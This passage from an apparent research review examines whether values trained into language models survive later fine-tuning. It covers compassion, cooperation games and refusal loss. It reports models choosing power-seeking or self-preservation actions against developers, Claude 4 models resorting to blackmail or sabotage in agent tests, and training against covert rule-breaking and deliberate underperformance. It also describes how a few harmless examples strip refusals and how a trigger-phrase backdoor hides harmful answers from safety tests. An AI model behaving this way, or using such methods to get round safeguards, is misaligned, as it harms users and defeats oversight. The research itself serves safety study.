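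Part of the fall may also be a general loss of quality. On ANIMA's control questions, which check basic judgement about which beings deserve moral concern, the model scored 56 percent before fine-tuning, 22 percent after helpfulness training and 78 percent after coding training. Two of 20 sampled answers from the helpfulness-trained model were incoherent or garbled. When asked whether it was acceptable to kill microbes on Jupiter's moon Europa, this model gave a muddled reply and passed the question on to "our bio-division". Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that Dolly contains poor examples and that the helpfulness-trained model's low control score is consistent with a broad loss of ability.

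Some of the 25-point fall may also come from shorter answers, which have less room to mention an animal's interests. In the wild-horse example, the helpfulness-trained model wrote a few sentences, while the coding-trained model went through the benefits and problems of several options. Seawell and colleagues list a preference for certain lengths or styles as a possible bias of the grading model, but they didn't compare answers of equal length.

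The evidence for one of their wider claims, that helpfulness training harms moral reasoning in general, is weak for a different reason. They report that the coding-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points on English questions about moral uncertainty, and that this gap disappeared once they added questions in Hindi and Malay. But their breakdown by language gives an English gap of only 2.8 points, which isn't statistically significant. Only this smaller figure fits the combined result. The coding-trained model was 5.3 points behind in Hindi and 0.8 behind in Malay, so a 2.8-point lead in English would put it about 1 point behind overall, which is what they found. The larger gap comes from a separate run with five answers per question instead of three, a difference that shouldn't change the result so much.

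### Overlap between old values and new data

Seawell and colleagues think new training damages an existing value most when both rely on the same parts of the network. Everyday help, like compassion, often involves opinions and judgements, but programming mostly doesn't. They cite earlier theoretical work in which the harm from fine-tuning grows with this overlap, and earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on code reduced safety less than fine-tuning on chat. They also suggest that, because people seldom ask for concern about animals and may not welcome it, training a model to satisfy users could teach it to leave such concerns out.

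The study didn't measure overlap inside the network. Much of Dolly consists of tasks such as summarizing a text or extracting facts from it, which call for few moral judgements, so the overlap could instead lie in the form of the answers. Dolly trains a model to reply in prose to ordinary requests like the farmer's question, and the model may have carried over Dolly's brisk, practical style. Programming examples give no practice in answering such a question. The comparison also has only two subjects, so it can't show whether helpfulness data are unusually harmful or coding data unusually harmless. Training on a third subject, such as mathematics, would help to separate these possibilities.

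If either version of the explanation is right, training on customer service or negotiation could weaken a model's fairness more than training on code would, even if no example rewarded unfairness. The lost fairness might then be relatively easy to restore. Seawell and colleagues mention evidence from other work that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers it is doing, which would suppress the compassion without destroying it.

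### Values that lasted and values that faded

Documents about good conduct had a more lasting effect in a study that added them during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which pursued something like power or self-preservation against the developers' wishes. The model trained with the added documents chose this misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on ordinary text.

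Each of these scenarios had thousands of matching documents in the training data. On other scenarios, which came from a textbook and had no matching documents, the rates were 6 and 40 percent, so the effect didn't depend on training on documents about the same scenario. Adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of training, gave most of the benefit.

Both models then received the same assistant training, about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time and the ordinary model 34 percent. The gap had shrunk from 36 to 25 points, mostly because the ordinary model had improved. The comparison with the earlier test is rough because that test used a different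 prompt.

The model with the added documents became slightly worse in several settings. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two kinds of training. Their documents covered deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in the assistant training mainly covered toxic or dangerous requests.

OpenAI used documents from the same collection in the experiment described earlier and concludes that their effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but its results don't clearly show the effects disappearing over time. The documents about good behaviour still helped on the multiple-choice questions, where the scores of the model trained on them stayed level or fell slightly during RL. In the agent tests, the documents made no difference on average. They may never have affected the model's behaviour there, which would be a failure to generalize and not a loss. In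 most of the conversation tests, the models behaved better as RL went on, and this improvement was larger than any effect of the documents.

Both studies found an odd result in models trained on documents about bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained a model on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems. Before assistant training, it chose the misaligned action 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model, but after the same assistant training it chose that action less often than the ordinary model did. OpenAI's model trained on documents about bad behaviour did at least as well in conversation as its model trained on neither kind of document. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. Earlier training can therefore have a lasting influence even if the disposition it produced does not persist.

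The benefit of training on Kutasov and colleagues' constitutional documents lasted through RL that favoured the same behaviour, though the model trained without them also improved. The researchers found that older habits can return in situations the later training doesn't cover. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models was chat, and the models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in tests where they acted as agents. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. Adding tools to the harmlessness training substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

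The last of these studies, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), directly trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. It used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the effect of this training weakened only slightly when the models had further RL to improve their capabilities.

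The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Earlier training | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about a constitution | RL for harmlessness | Full advantage kept |
| Schoen and colleagues | Reasoning about rules against covert action | RL for capabilities | Slight weakening |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about well-behaved AI | Assistant training with some safety examples | Most of the gap kept |
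| OpenAI | Documents about well-behaved AI | Reasoning training without safety examples | Effect remained only near the documents' subject |
| Seawell and colleagues | Texts about compassion for animals | Helpfulness or coding examples | Large fall after helpfulness, no clear change after coding (supervised) |

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training may last when later RL doesn't reward the opposite behaviour. This fits the first two rows, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the score still fell after training on Dolly, which doesn't reward cruelty to animals. Khursheed and colleagues' models also often lost their preference for American companies under RL with harmless requests. On a test of lying, the models became more honest in the first two stages of character training. They returned close to their original level in the third, even though it rewarded them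 for following a constitution that included instructions to be honest.

How closely the test resembles the earlier training seems to matter at least as much. The documents used by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI had their clearest effects on questions about the kinds of choices the documents described. OpenAI's tests of agents were much less similar to its documents. It may also help if a model has practised the conduct, as in deliberative alignment, instead of only reading about other AI systems that behave well. But the five studies also differ in model size, amount of training and the behaviour they measured, so they can't show how much each difference contributes.

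### Cooperation in seven model families

*CoopShift* measured cooperation directly in seven families of open models, comparing three versions of each. The base model had only been pretrained, the second version had also had supervised fine-tuning, and the third had then had preference tuning or RL. None of the developers is known to have trained these models specifically to cooperate, so the comparison shows how ordinary post-training affects whatever cooperation the base models had.

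Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. The prompt stated that another round would follow with 99 percent probability and that the goal was to maximise long-run points. At each decision, they had access to either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The table covers the five games where all players have the same two choices. It gives cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible, averaged over four payoff settings per game.

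| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | Supervised | Preference or RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a pool that everyone shares | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay a cost to benefit the two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | Pay for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 76% | 47% | 40% |
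| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Cooperation fell in every game, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Groups also earned fewer points in the public goods and donation games.

Showing models more history also lowered cooperation, much more after post-training. Across these five games and a sixth about trust, showing 40 rounds instead of 2 reduced cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference tuning or RL. With the longer history, both post-trained versions cooperated less in all seven families, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more. The fall after supervised fine-tuning was 6.9 points larger than in the base models, but seven families is a small sample, and the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 14 points.

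The researchers suggest that a feedback loop may be the cause. If one player defects and the other defects in response, each sees the other's defection, and both may be slow to forgive. With a longer record, the players continue to see old defections.

### Whether post-training erodes cooperation

The donation game gives reason to doubt that the base models were cooperating in any meaningful sense, so these results may not show that ordinary post-training makes models less cooperative. Base models donated between 53 and 54 percent of the time whether the total benefit was 1.1 or 2.4 times the cost. A player who chose at random would also donate about half the time at either benefit level.

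The models behind this average differed widely, though. Three base models donated 89 to 100 percent of the time, two donated less than 2 percent of the time, and the other two donated 42 and 48 percent of the time. Most of them were therefore not choosing at random. The payoffs made little difference to what any of the models chose.

The three base models that nearly always donated belong to the SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu families, and they usually cooperated in the other games too. SmolLM2's base model cooperated about 99 percent of the time or more in all five games. But in the traveler's dilemma, where both players can do well by claiming high amounts, it nearly always made one of the lowest claims. A model that just chose the first option would behave this way if the prompts listed the cooperative action first in the five games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma.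 Tennant and colleagues' models had similarly tended to choose by label or position.

These three families account for most of the apparent loss. The next table shows the difference in cooperation between the third version of each model and the base model, first for all seven families and then for the other four.

| Game | Change in all seven families (points) | Change in the other four (points) |
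|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −21 | +20 |
| Common resource | −41 | −20 |
| Donation | −44 | −10 |
| Volunteer | −36 | −9 |
| Assurance | −9 | −3 |

The average fall across the five games shrinks from 30 points to 4, and cooperation in the public goods game rises in all four remaining families. This is only a rough check, because leaving out the families that started highest makes a fall less likely to appear, and even near-constant cooperation might reflect a real tendency in some of these models. Still, the overall averages depend heavily on three models whose choices hardly changed with how much they would give up by cooperating.

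Some of the decline looks real. In the common resource game, cooperation fell after post-training from 48 percent to 9 percent in the Olmo 3 family and from 63 percent to 31 percent in the Zephyr family. Neither base model had been close to always cooperating. But in the traveler's dilemma, where higher claims are more cooperative, post-trained models made higher claims than base models.

Less cooperation isn't always worse for the group, either. In the volunteer game, one volunteer out of three players is enough, and any others bear the cost without adding to the benefit. If volunteering costs seven eighths of the benefit and players decide independently, a 70 percent chance of volunteering, the base models' average at this cost, gives each player an expected gain of 0.36 of the benefit. At 34 percent, the average after preference tuning or RL, the expected gain is 0.41. When the cost of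 volunteering is low, the higher rate is better.

Post-training also made cooperation more sensitive to the payoffs. As the return to each player on a contributed point in the public goods game dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell from 60 to 57 percent in the base models and from 42 to 31 percent in the models with preference tuning or RL. The prompt included an instruction to earn as many long-run points as possible, so part of the change may come from better instruction-following. A model that began following this instruction after post-training would cooperate less in some games without having lost any concern for others.

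The effect of history also fits this explanation. A model that always makes the same choice can't react to what its partner did, and in the three families whose base models nearly always cooperated, those models' cooperation changed by less than 2 points when they saw more rounds. Two other base models cooperated less with a longer history, by 7.6 and 6.0 points, almost as much as the average model after supervised fine-tuning. In one of those two families, InternLM2, post-training made the drop smaller. Post-training may therefore have taught most of these models to respond to their partners, which then reduced cooperation when two copies played each other.

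In further tests, models saw the same records of past play, so differences in their own games couldn't affect the result. In the common resource game, models cooperated more when told that play would probably continue than when told this was the last round. The difference was 6 points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after preference tuning or RL. We would expect this from players who think about future rounds, whether or not they care about anyone else.

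In the public goods game, however, models also cooperated less in an announced final round when they could see past play, by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after preference tuning or RL. A purely selfish player would have ignored the record, because no later round could bring reward or punishment. The models may have been responding to how their partners had behaved, although the effect varied greatly between model families.

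Even if the decline is real, the comparison can't identify its cause, because each stage changes the data, the training method and the model's way of answering at once. Training for the third version also differed between families, with preference tuning in four, RL from human feedback in two and RL on mathematics in one. Both players change from one stage to the next, so a slight difference in how a model responds to defection could grow into a large difference over 200 rounds. In the public goods game, about 90 percent of the variation in the gap between the base and supervised models came from differences between families, and about 10 percent from differences between payoffs within a family.

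Tests of a single decision can also miss a fall in cooperation in repeated play, so a developer who relies on them might conclude that the last training stage made the model more cooperative. In a one-off public goods game, models cooperated about 9 points more after preference tuning or RL than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but this advantage disappeared over 200 rounds. In the volunteer game, they went from cooperating 3 points more to 7 points less, and the change was in the same direction in all seven model families.

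### One family through seven stages

The researchers followed one model family, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, through four more stages of RL. The table shows its average cooperation in the five games and the trust game.

| Latest stage of training | One-off decision | Repeated play, 40 rounds visible | Change from showing 40 rounds instead of 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57.8% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
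| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RL from human preferences | 50.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| RL for following instructions | 66.1% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| RL on mathematics | 63.4% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| RL on programming | 59.9% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| RL on software repair | 60.4% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Cooperation in repeated play fell by 16 points over the first two stages of post-training, then rose by 17 points in the next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. That training has no obvious connection with cooperation. The finished model cooperated about as often as the base model. For this family's third version, the comparison of all seven families used the model trained on human preferences, which cooperated least. If the researchers had used the finished model instead, they would have found almost no change in how often this family cooperated,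 though it would still have reacted somewhat more strongly to history than the base model.

It isn't clear why instruction-following training restored cooperation. The model also almost stopped responding to the payoffs at this stage. Before the training, it cooperated 12.6 points less under the least favourable payoffs in the five games than under the most favourable, and afterwards the gap was 0.8 points. The model may have gone back to cooperating with little regard for the payoffs. But after the programming stage, the gap was back to 12.6 points and cooperation was still well above its low point, so indifference to payoffs doesn't seem to explain the whole recovery. These figures vary a good deal between repeated runs.

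The last three stages rewarded correct mathematical answers, working programs and repairs that matched known solutions. Together they changed cooperation in repeated play by less than 2 points. This is some evidence that RL that rewards success at tasks with no other players can leave cooperation almost unchanged, though it comes from a single model family that nobody had deliberately trained to cooperate.

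## How small amounts of fine-tuning weaken refusals, and what slows the loss

Researchers have studied the loss of refusals, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, far more than the loss of cooperation. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on ten well-chosen examples can restore them. Cooperation may be similarly easy to suppress, since developers also add it late to a model that already knows how to do the opposite. But refusing is simpler than cooperating, and later training rarely rewards refusal.

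### Ten examples in 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on a few harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 new harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating. Ten examples raised this share from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents. Llama's share rose from 0.3 to 50 percent after only five updates to its weights.

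Ten other examples that trained the models to be obedient, but contained nothing harmful, raised the rates to as much as 87 and 72 percent. Screening the data for harmful content would not have prevented this increase.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals less. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly, the dataset that later lowered the compassion scores of Seawell and colleagues' model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

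### A hundred harmless examples in 2026

More recent open models can lose their refusals after fine-tuning on a much smaller amount of ordinary data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They first gave some copies extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

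| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
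| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

The copies with 256 extra safety examples had perfect scores before fine-tuning but ended up less safe than the ordinary models in seven of eight comparisons, so a perfect score is poor evidence that refusals will last.

These results don't show that newer models are more fragile than those of 2023. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes instead of one, with smaller batches and a higher learning rate than Qi and colleagues had used for Llama on ordinary data. This harsher training damaged more than refusals. When all weights were trained, the ordinary Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69 to 55 percent after 100 examples and to 28 percent after 5,000, close to the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74 to 70 percent after 100 examples, so it lost refusals with less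 damage to its other abilities.

### Refusal in the first few words

Refusals may be this fragile because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The study found that a model without safety training became about as safe as a safety-trained one when it was made to begin with a simple refusal phrase. A safety-trained model that doesn't refuse at the start will often go on to give the harmful answer.

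If so, ordinary fine-tuning needs to change little to weaken refusals. Nearly every example in a dataset such as Alpaca starts by answering the question, so training on it raises the probability of the openings that safety training made less likely.

Guo and colleagues found good support for this. They made fine-tuned Llama models begin each answer with a short apology, without changing any weights. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the copy with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the copy with 256, so the opening words don't fully explain the unsafe answers.

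### A few sensitive directions

Another explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity, disabled refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different directions, though steering along any of them had similar effects. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a region of its own.

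Even if refusal depends on only a few directions, it isn't obvious why unrelated training should affect them. A random update to a model with n parameters has, on average, d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, that fraction is one in 8 million.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that the first updates avoid the sensitive directions, but that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends training into them. In their theory, the distance moved into these directions grows at least as fast as γt², where t is training time and γ is the strength of the bending. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by λ, a measure of how sharply safety depends on the sensitive directions. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at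 least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, so doubling the training time could multiply it by 16. The proof assumes that this bending occurs and that the original model is already optimal at the safety behaviour, so it doesn't show how often real fine-tuning meets these conditions.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), refusals did collapse late, but the weights moved differently from what Springer and colleagues' theory might suggest. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that deliberately harmful training would take them. The weights moved quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. The researchers suggest that a model stays fairly safe under moderate drift but fails abruptly once it leaves a safe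 region. This isn't a direct test of the theory, because the two groups define the dangerous directions differently. Still, a safety test early in fine-tuning could miss most of the eventual loss.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. They prove, under assumptions about the data, that adding a little new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data should worsen about 1,000 times as much. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches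 the weaker spring more.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned small Llama and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

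The theorem is a doubtful explanation for this result, because it assumes the model trains on the old and new data together, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. Its assumption is closer to full replay, which preserved old behaviour in the small networks of Brennan and colleagues.

A rapid fall also doesn't show that pretraining is pulling the model back, since training on unsafe answers would push any model towards giving them. The two-action calculation for imitation predicts that the log-odds will fall faster from a higher starting point. But it doesn't predict that the safer model will end up less safe than the other, so that part of the result needs another explanation.

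Guo and colleagues' results only partly fit elasticity. Their models with 256 extra safety examples were usually less durable than those with none, as elasticity would suggest. But those with 10,000 were safer after fine-tuning than those with 256 in seven of eight comparisons. Brennan and colleagues' counting agent doesn't fit the whole pattern either, because it becomes harder to reverse with more experience.

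### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model may recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models recognize harm and refuse requests through separate mechanisms, and that some prompts suppress refusal without changing the model's internal judgement of the request. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data similarly leaves recognition intact but disrupts the process by which it leads to refusal.

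Each layer of the Llama model favours some words over others at the start of an answer. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but answering words gained strength earlier and ended up ahead. In a further test, copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence about where the damage occurred than it seems. A model chooses its next word almost directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state would restore the first word wherever the damage was.

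The ease of recovery is better evidence that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals without erasing what they depend on. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Models trained on insecure code were also re-aligned quickly. However, a model that refused everything would also score zero. The researchers checked for lost ability with question-answering tests, which might not reveal that a model had begun refusing harmless requests.

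Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from a few examples whose updates directly oppose safety training. They used two existing methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with that training. After fine-tuning on these examples, the ordinary Llama model still gave unsafe answers 53 percent of the time with one selection and 67 percent with the other, compared with 76 percent for random examples. Conflict seems to increase the damage without being necessary for it.

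### Harmless questions that a model used to refuse

Some harmless data are riskier than others because they change how the model decides whether to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned models on harmless questions that the models had tended to refuse, paired with helpful answers. The models learned to answer these questions and sometimes began answering harmful ones too.

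Training weakened refusals of other harmful requests less when the model could learn a narrow exception. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 91 percent of the questions in one training set and 94 percent in another. It answered 69 percent of a separate group of harmful requests after training on the first set, but 5 percent after training on the second. The rate was apparently lower because the questions in the second set shared a superficial feature, which let the model learn to answer them without changing when it refused other requests. The researchers ran each condition once and counted any response without a refusal phrase as an answer, but the gap is too wide to dismiss easily.

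Elasticity doesn't explain this gap, because both runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same training procedure. The new behaviour the examples taught must have mattered. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) connects this to elasticity by proposing that examples far from the model's current answers trigger the return towards pretraining.

The two 2026 studies disagree about how much ordinary data weakens refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that it had comparatively little effect, while Guo and colleagues found that 100 ordinary examples removed most refusals in the same Llama model. Differences in training settings may explain this. A developer could find and remove training questions that the model currently refuses, but this would not be enough if any harmless data can weaken refusals.

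### Keeping safety examples in the training

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples, which show refusals, into the new data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced its rate of harmful answers from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and adding 1,000 did not reduce it further. In every case, the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

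Repairing a model afterwards may work better, since ten examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. Most ability test scores changed little after the repair. The main exception was a Llama model fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples, which lost 10.6 points on a reading test when it was repaired.

Adding safety examples can also hide harmful behavior from safety tests. Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals together with harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of requests without the trigger and 63.3 percent of requests with it, so a safety test without the trigger would have detected almost nothing wrong.

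*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds the same idea into the training objective for code-writing models, reinforcing refusal while the model learns the new task.

### Limiting how the weights change

Another approach penalizes the model for moving away from its original weights. *SLDR* (2026) describes one such method, Lisa, which also alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data. The late loss of safety in Qwen3-8B gives some reason to expect such a penalty to help, because the model stayed fairly safe while its weights had moved only moderately. But the penalty also makes it harder for the model to learn what the user wants to teach it.

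Some penalties measure changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. A penalty computed only on the prompts in the new data could stay small while answers to harmful requests change a great deal. This follows from Springer and colleagues' analysis, in which the loss of safety equals the change in the model's answers to safety-related prompts.

Restricting which weights can change protected refusals very well when models were fine-tuned on small amounts of harmless data. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 2.4 percent of the time with LoRA and 75.4 percent without it. With LoRA, its MMLU score hardly changed. The protection weakened with more data, and the unsafe rate with LoRA reached 44.8 percent after 5,000 examples. LoRA also doesn't stop a model from learning bad behaviour that the training directly rewards. Tennant and colleagues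 used it to train models that defected almost every time.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes a narrower restriction that protects only the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. This approach follows from the idea of shallow alignment, but it leaves later tokens unprotected. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite an attack that gets around defences of this kind.

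### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Two defences deliberately bring out the unwanted trait during training. Steering adds a pattern associated with the trait to the model's internal activity, while inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the prompt. The trainer removes the pattern or request afterwards, hoping the model won't show the trait without it.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared two defences, steering and inoculation, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's malice afterwards was 92 with no defence, 33 with steering and 32 with inoculation. The researchers also wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters to test whether the defences kept the model from learning a harmless habit. The model used capitals 99 percent of the time without a defence, 51 percent with steering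 and 55 percent with inoculation. Stronger versions of either defence blocked nearly all the malice but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

Steering was much better than inoculation at reducing a trait the model already had. When the researchers gave an already malicious model more malicious training, steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point. Inoculation did better when they used a single fixed prompt instead of choosing among three, but steering still reduced existing malice far more. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, inoculation was the better method, holding malice to 1 point while steering held it only to 56.

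Steering seems to work partly because the added pattern already supplies more of the trait than the training data contain, so training pushes the weights away from the trait. But when the part of each update that lay along the trait's direction was removed, without steering, the model learned malice almost as quickly. It could evidently learn the trait in other ways, which is a reason to doubt defences that protect only one direction.

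Inoculation also depends on the prompt eliciting the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to elicit the trait, possibly because the original model refused, and cites earlier evidence that prompts that don't elicit the trait protect less well. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports only partial protection against reward hacking in RL. It also cites work attributing part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt, since a model may link what it learns to that prompt. The bad behaviour could then return under similar prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow these triggers and keep wanted traits by adding clean examples under other prompts, including some that tell the model not to show the unwanted one.

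### When the trainer holds the weights

All these defences work only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose them, but anyone who downloads a model can leave them out. In that case, the developer's only option is to make the model resistant before releasing it.

Defences built into models have mostly failed to prevent tampering so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five with built-in defences, and searched for the most damaging settings for each. It scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers, and allowed a model to lose at most a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Every model reached at least 0.74. Larger models were no safer. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion parameters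 and 0.83 with 8 billion.

Of the built-in defences, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model scored 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. A tuned version of Booster, another defence, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weaker attack, in which harmful examples made up only 2 percent of the data and training lasted at most 64 steps. No version of either defence that the researchers tuned this way kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength harmful training.

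LoRA's protection also disappears when the training is deliberately harmful. Across the 21 models, such training gave an average score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 when all weights could change.

A company training a model for sales, by contrast, usually wants profit and may not particularly want to make the model dishonest, so it might accept a defence that reduces sales only slightly. But if dishonesty raises sales, as it raised customer satisfaction in the study by Liang and colleagues, the company has a reason to leave the defence out.

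### From refusals to cooperation

The evidence on refusals applies best to cooperation when later training directly favours the opposite behaviour, as it did with Baines and colleagues' profit examples and Khursheed and colleagues' rewards for rule-breaking. Ordinary fine-tuning may also change behaviours other than refusal. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, cite studies in which it made models more sycophantic and less willing to admit what they didn't know.

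Harmless training should probably weaken cooperation more slowly than it weakens refusals. Almost every example of ordinary help shows the model answering a request, which is the opposite of refusing, but few show it cheating a partner. This fits Nemotron-Cascade, whose cooperation hardly changed during RL on mathematics and programming. Data from negotiations or competitive games could be riskier. If a cooperative model holds back in a harmless contest such as chess, and training teaches it to play to win, it might become less cooperative elsewhere too. The findings of Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest this, though their experiments don't test it.

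Cooperation may be harder to restore than refusals. A short apology at the start of an answer can bring back many refusals, because refusing is usually a single early decision. A move in the prisoner's dilemma can be just as brief, but the right move depends on what the partner did and whether the two players will meet again. A few examples might bring back a general preference for cooperating without restoring the habit of punishing defectors. In a long negotiation, a model can become unfair at any point, so protecting its first few words would do little to keep it fair.

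Cooperation can also earn a model reward when its partners reciprocate, whereas refusing users usually earns nothing if the model is trained to satisfy them. A developer can therefore protect cooperation by choosing partners that reciprocate, without adding any safety data.

Of the defences described here, mixing in earlier training data has been tested in settings closest to cooperation. Brennan and colleagues, Tannenbaum, and Khursheed and colleagues all tried some form of it, with mixed results. Grant and colleagues tested steering and inoculation on six traits, including malice and sycophancy, but not on selfishness or cooperation.

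Some payoff training may accidentally include a form of inoculation. Tennant and colleagues prompted their models to get the highest possible score, so the models could have learned to defect partly as a response to that instruction. The test with two flatmates, which involved no points, only partly supports this, because the selfish models were still somewhat selfish in it.
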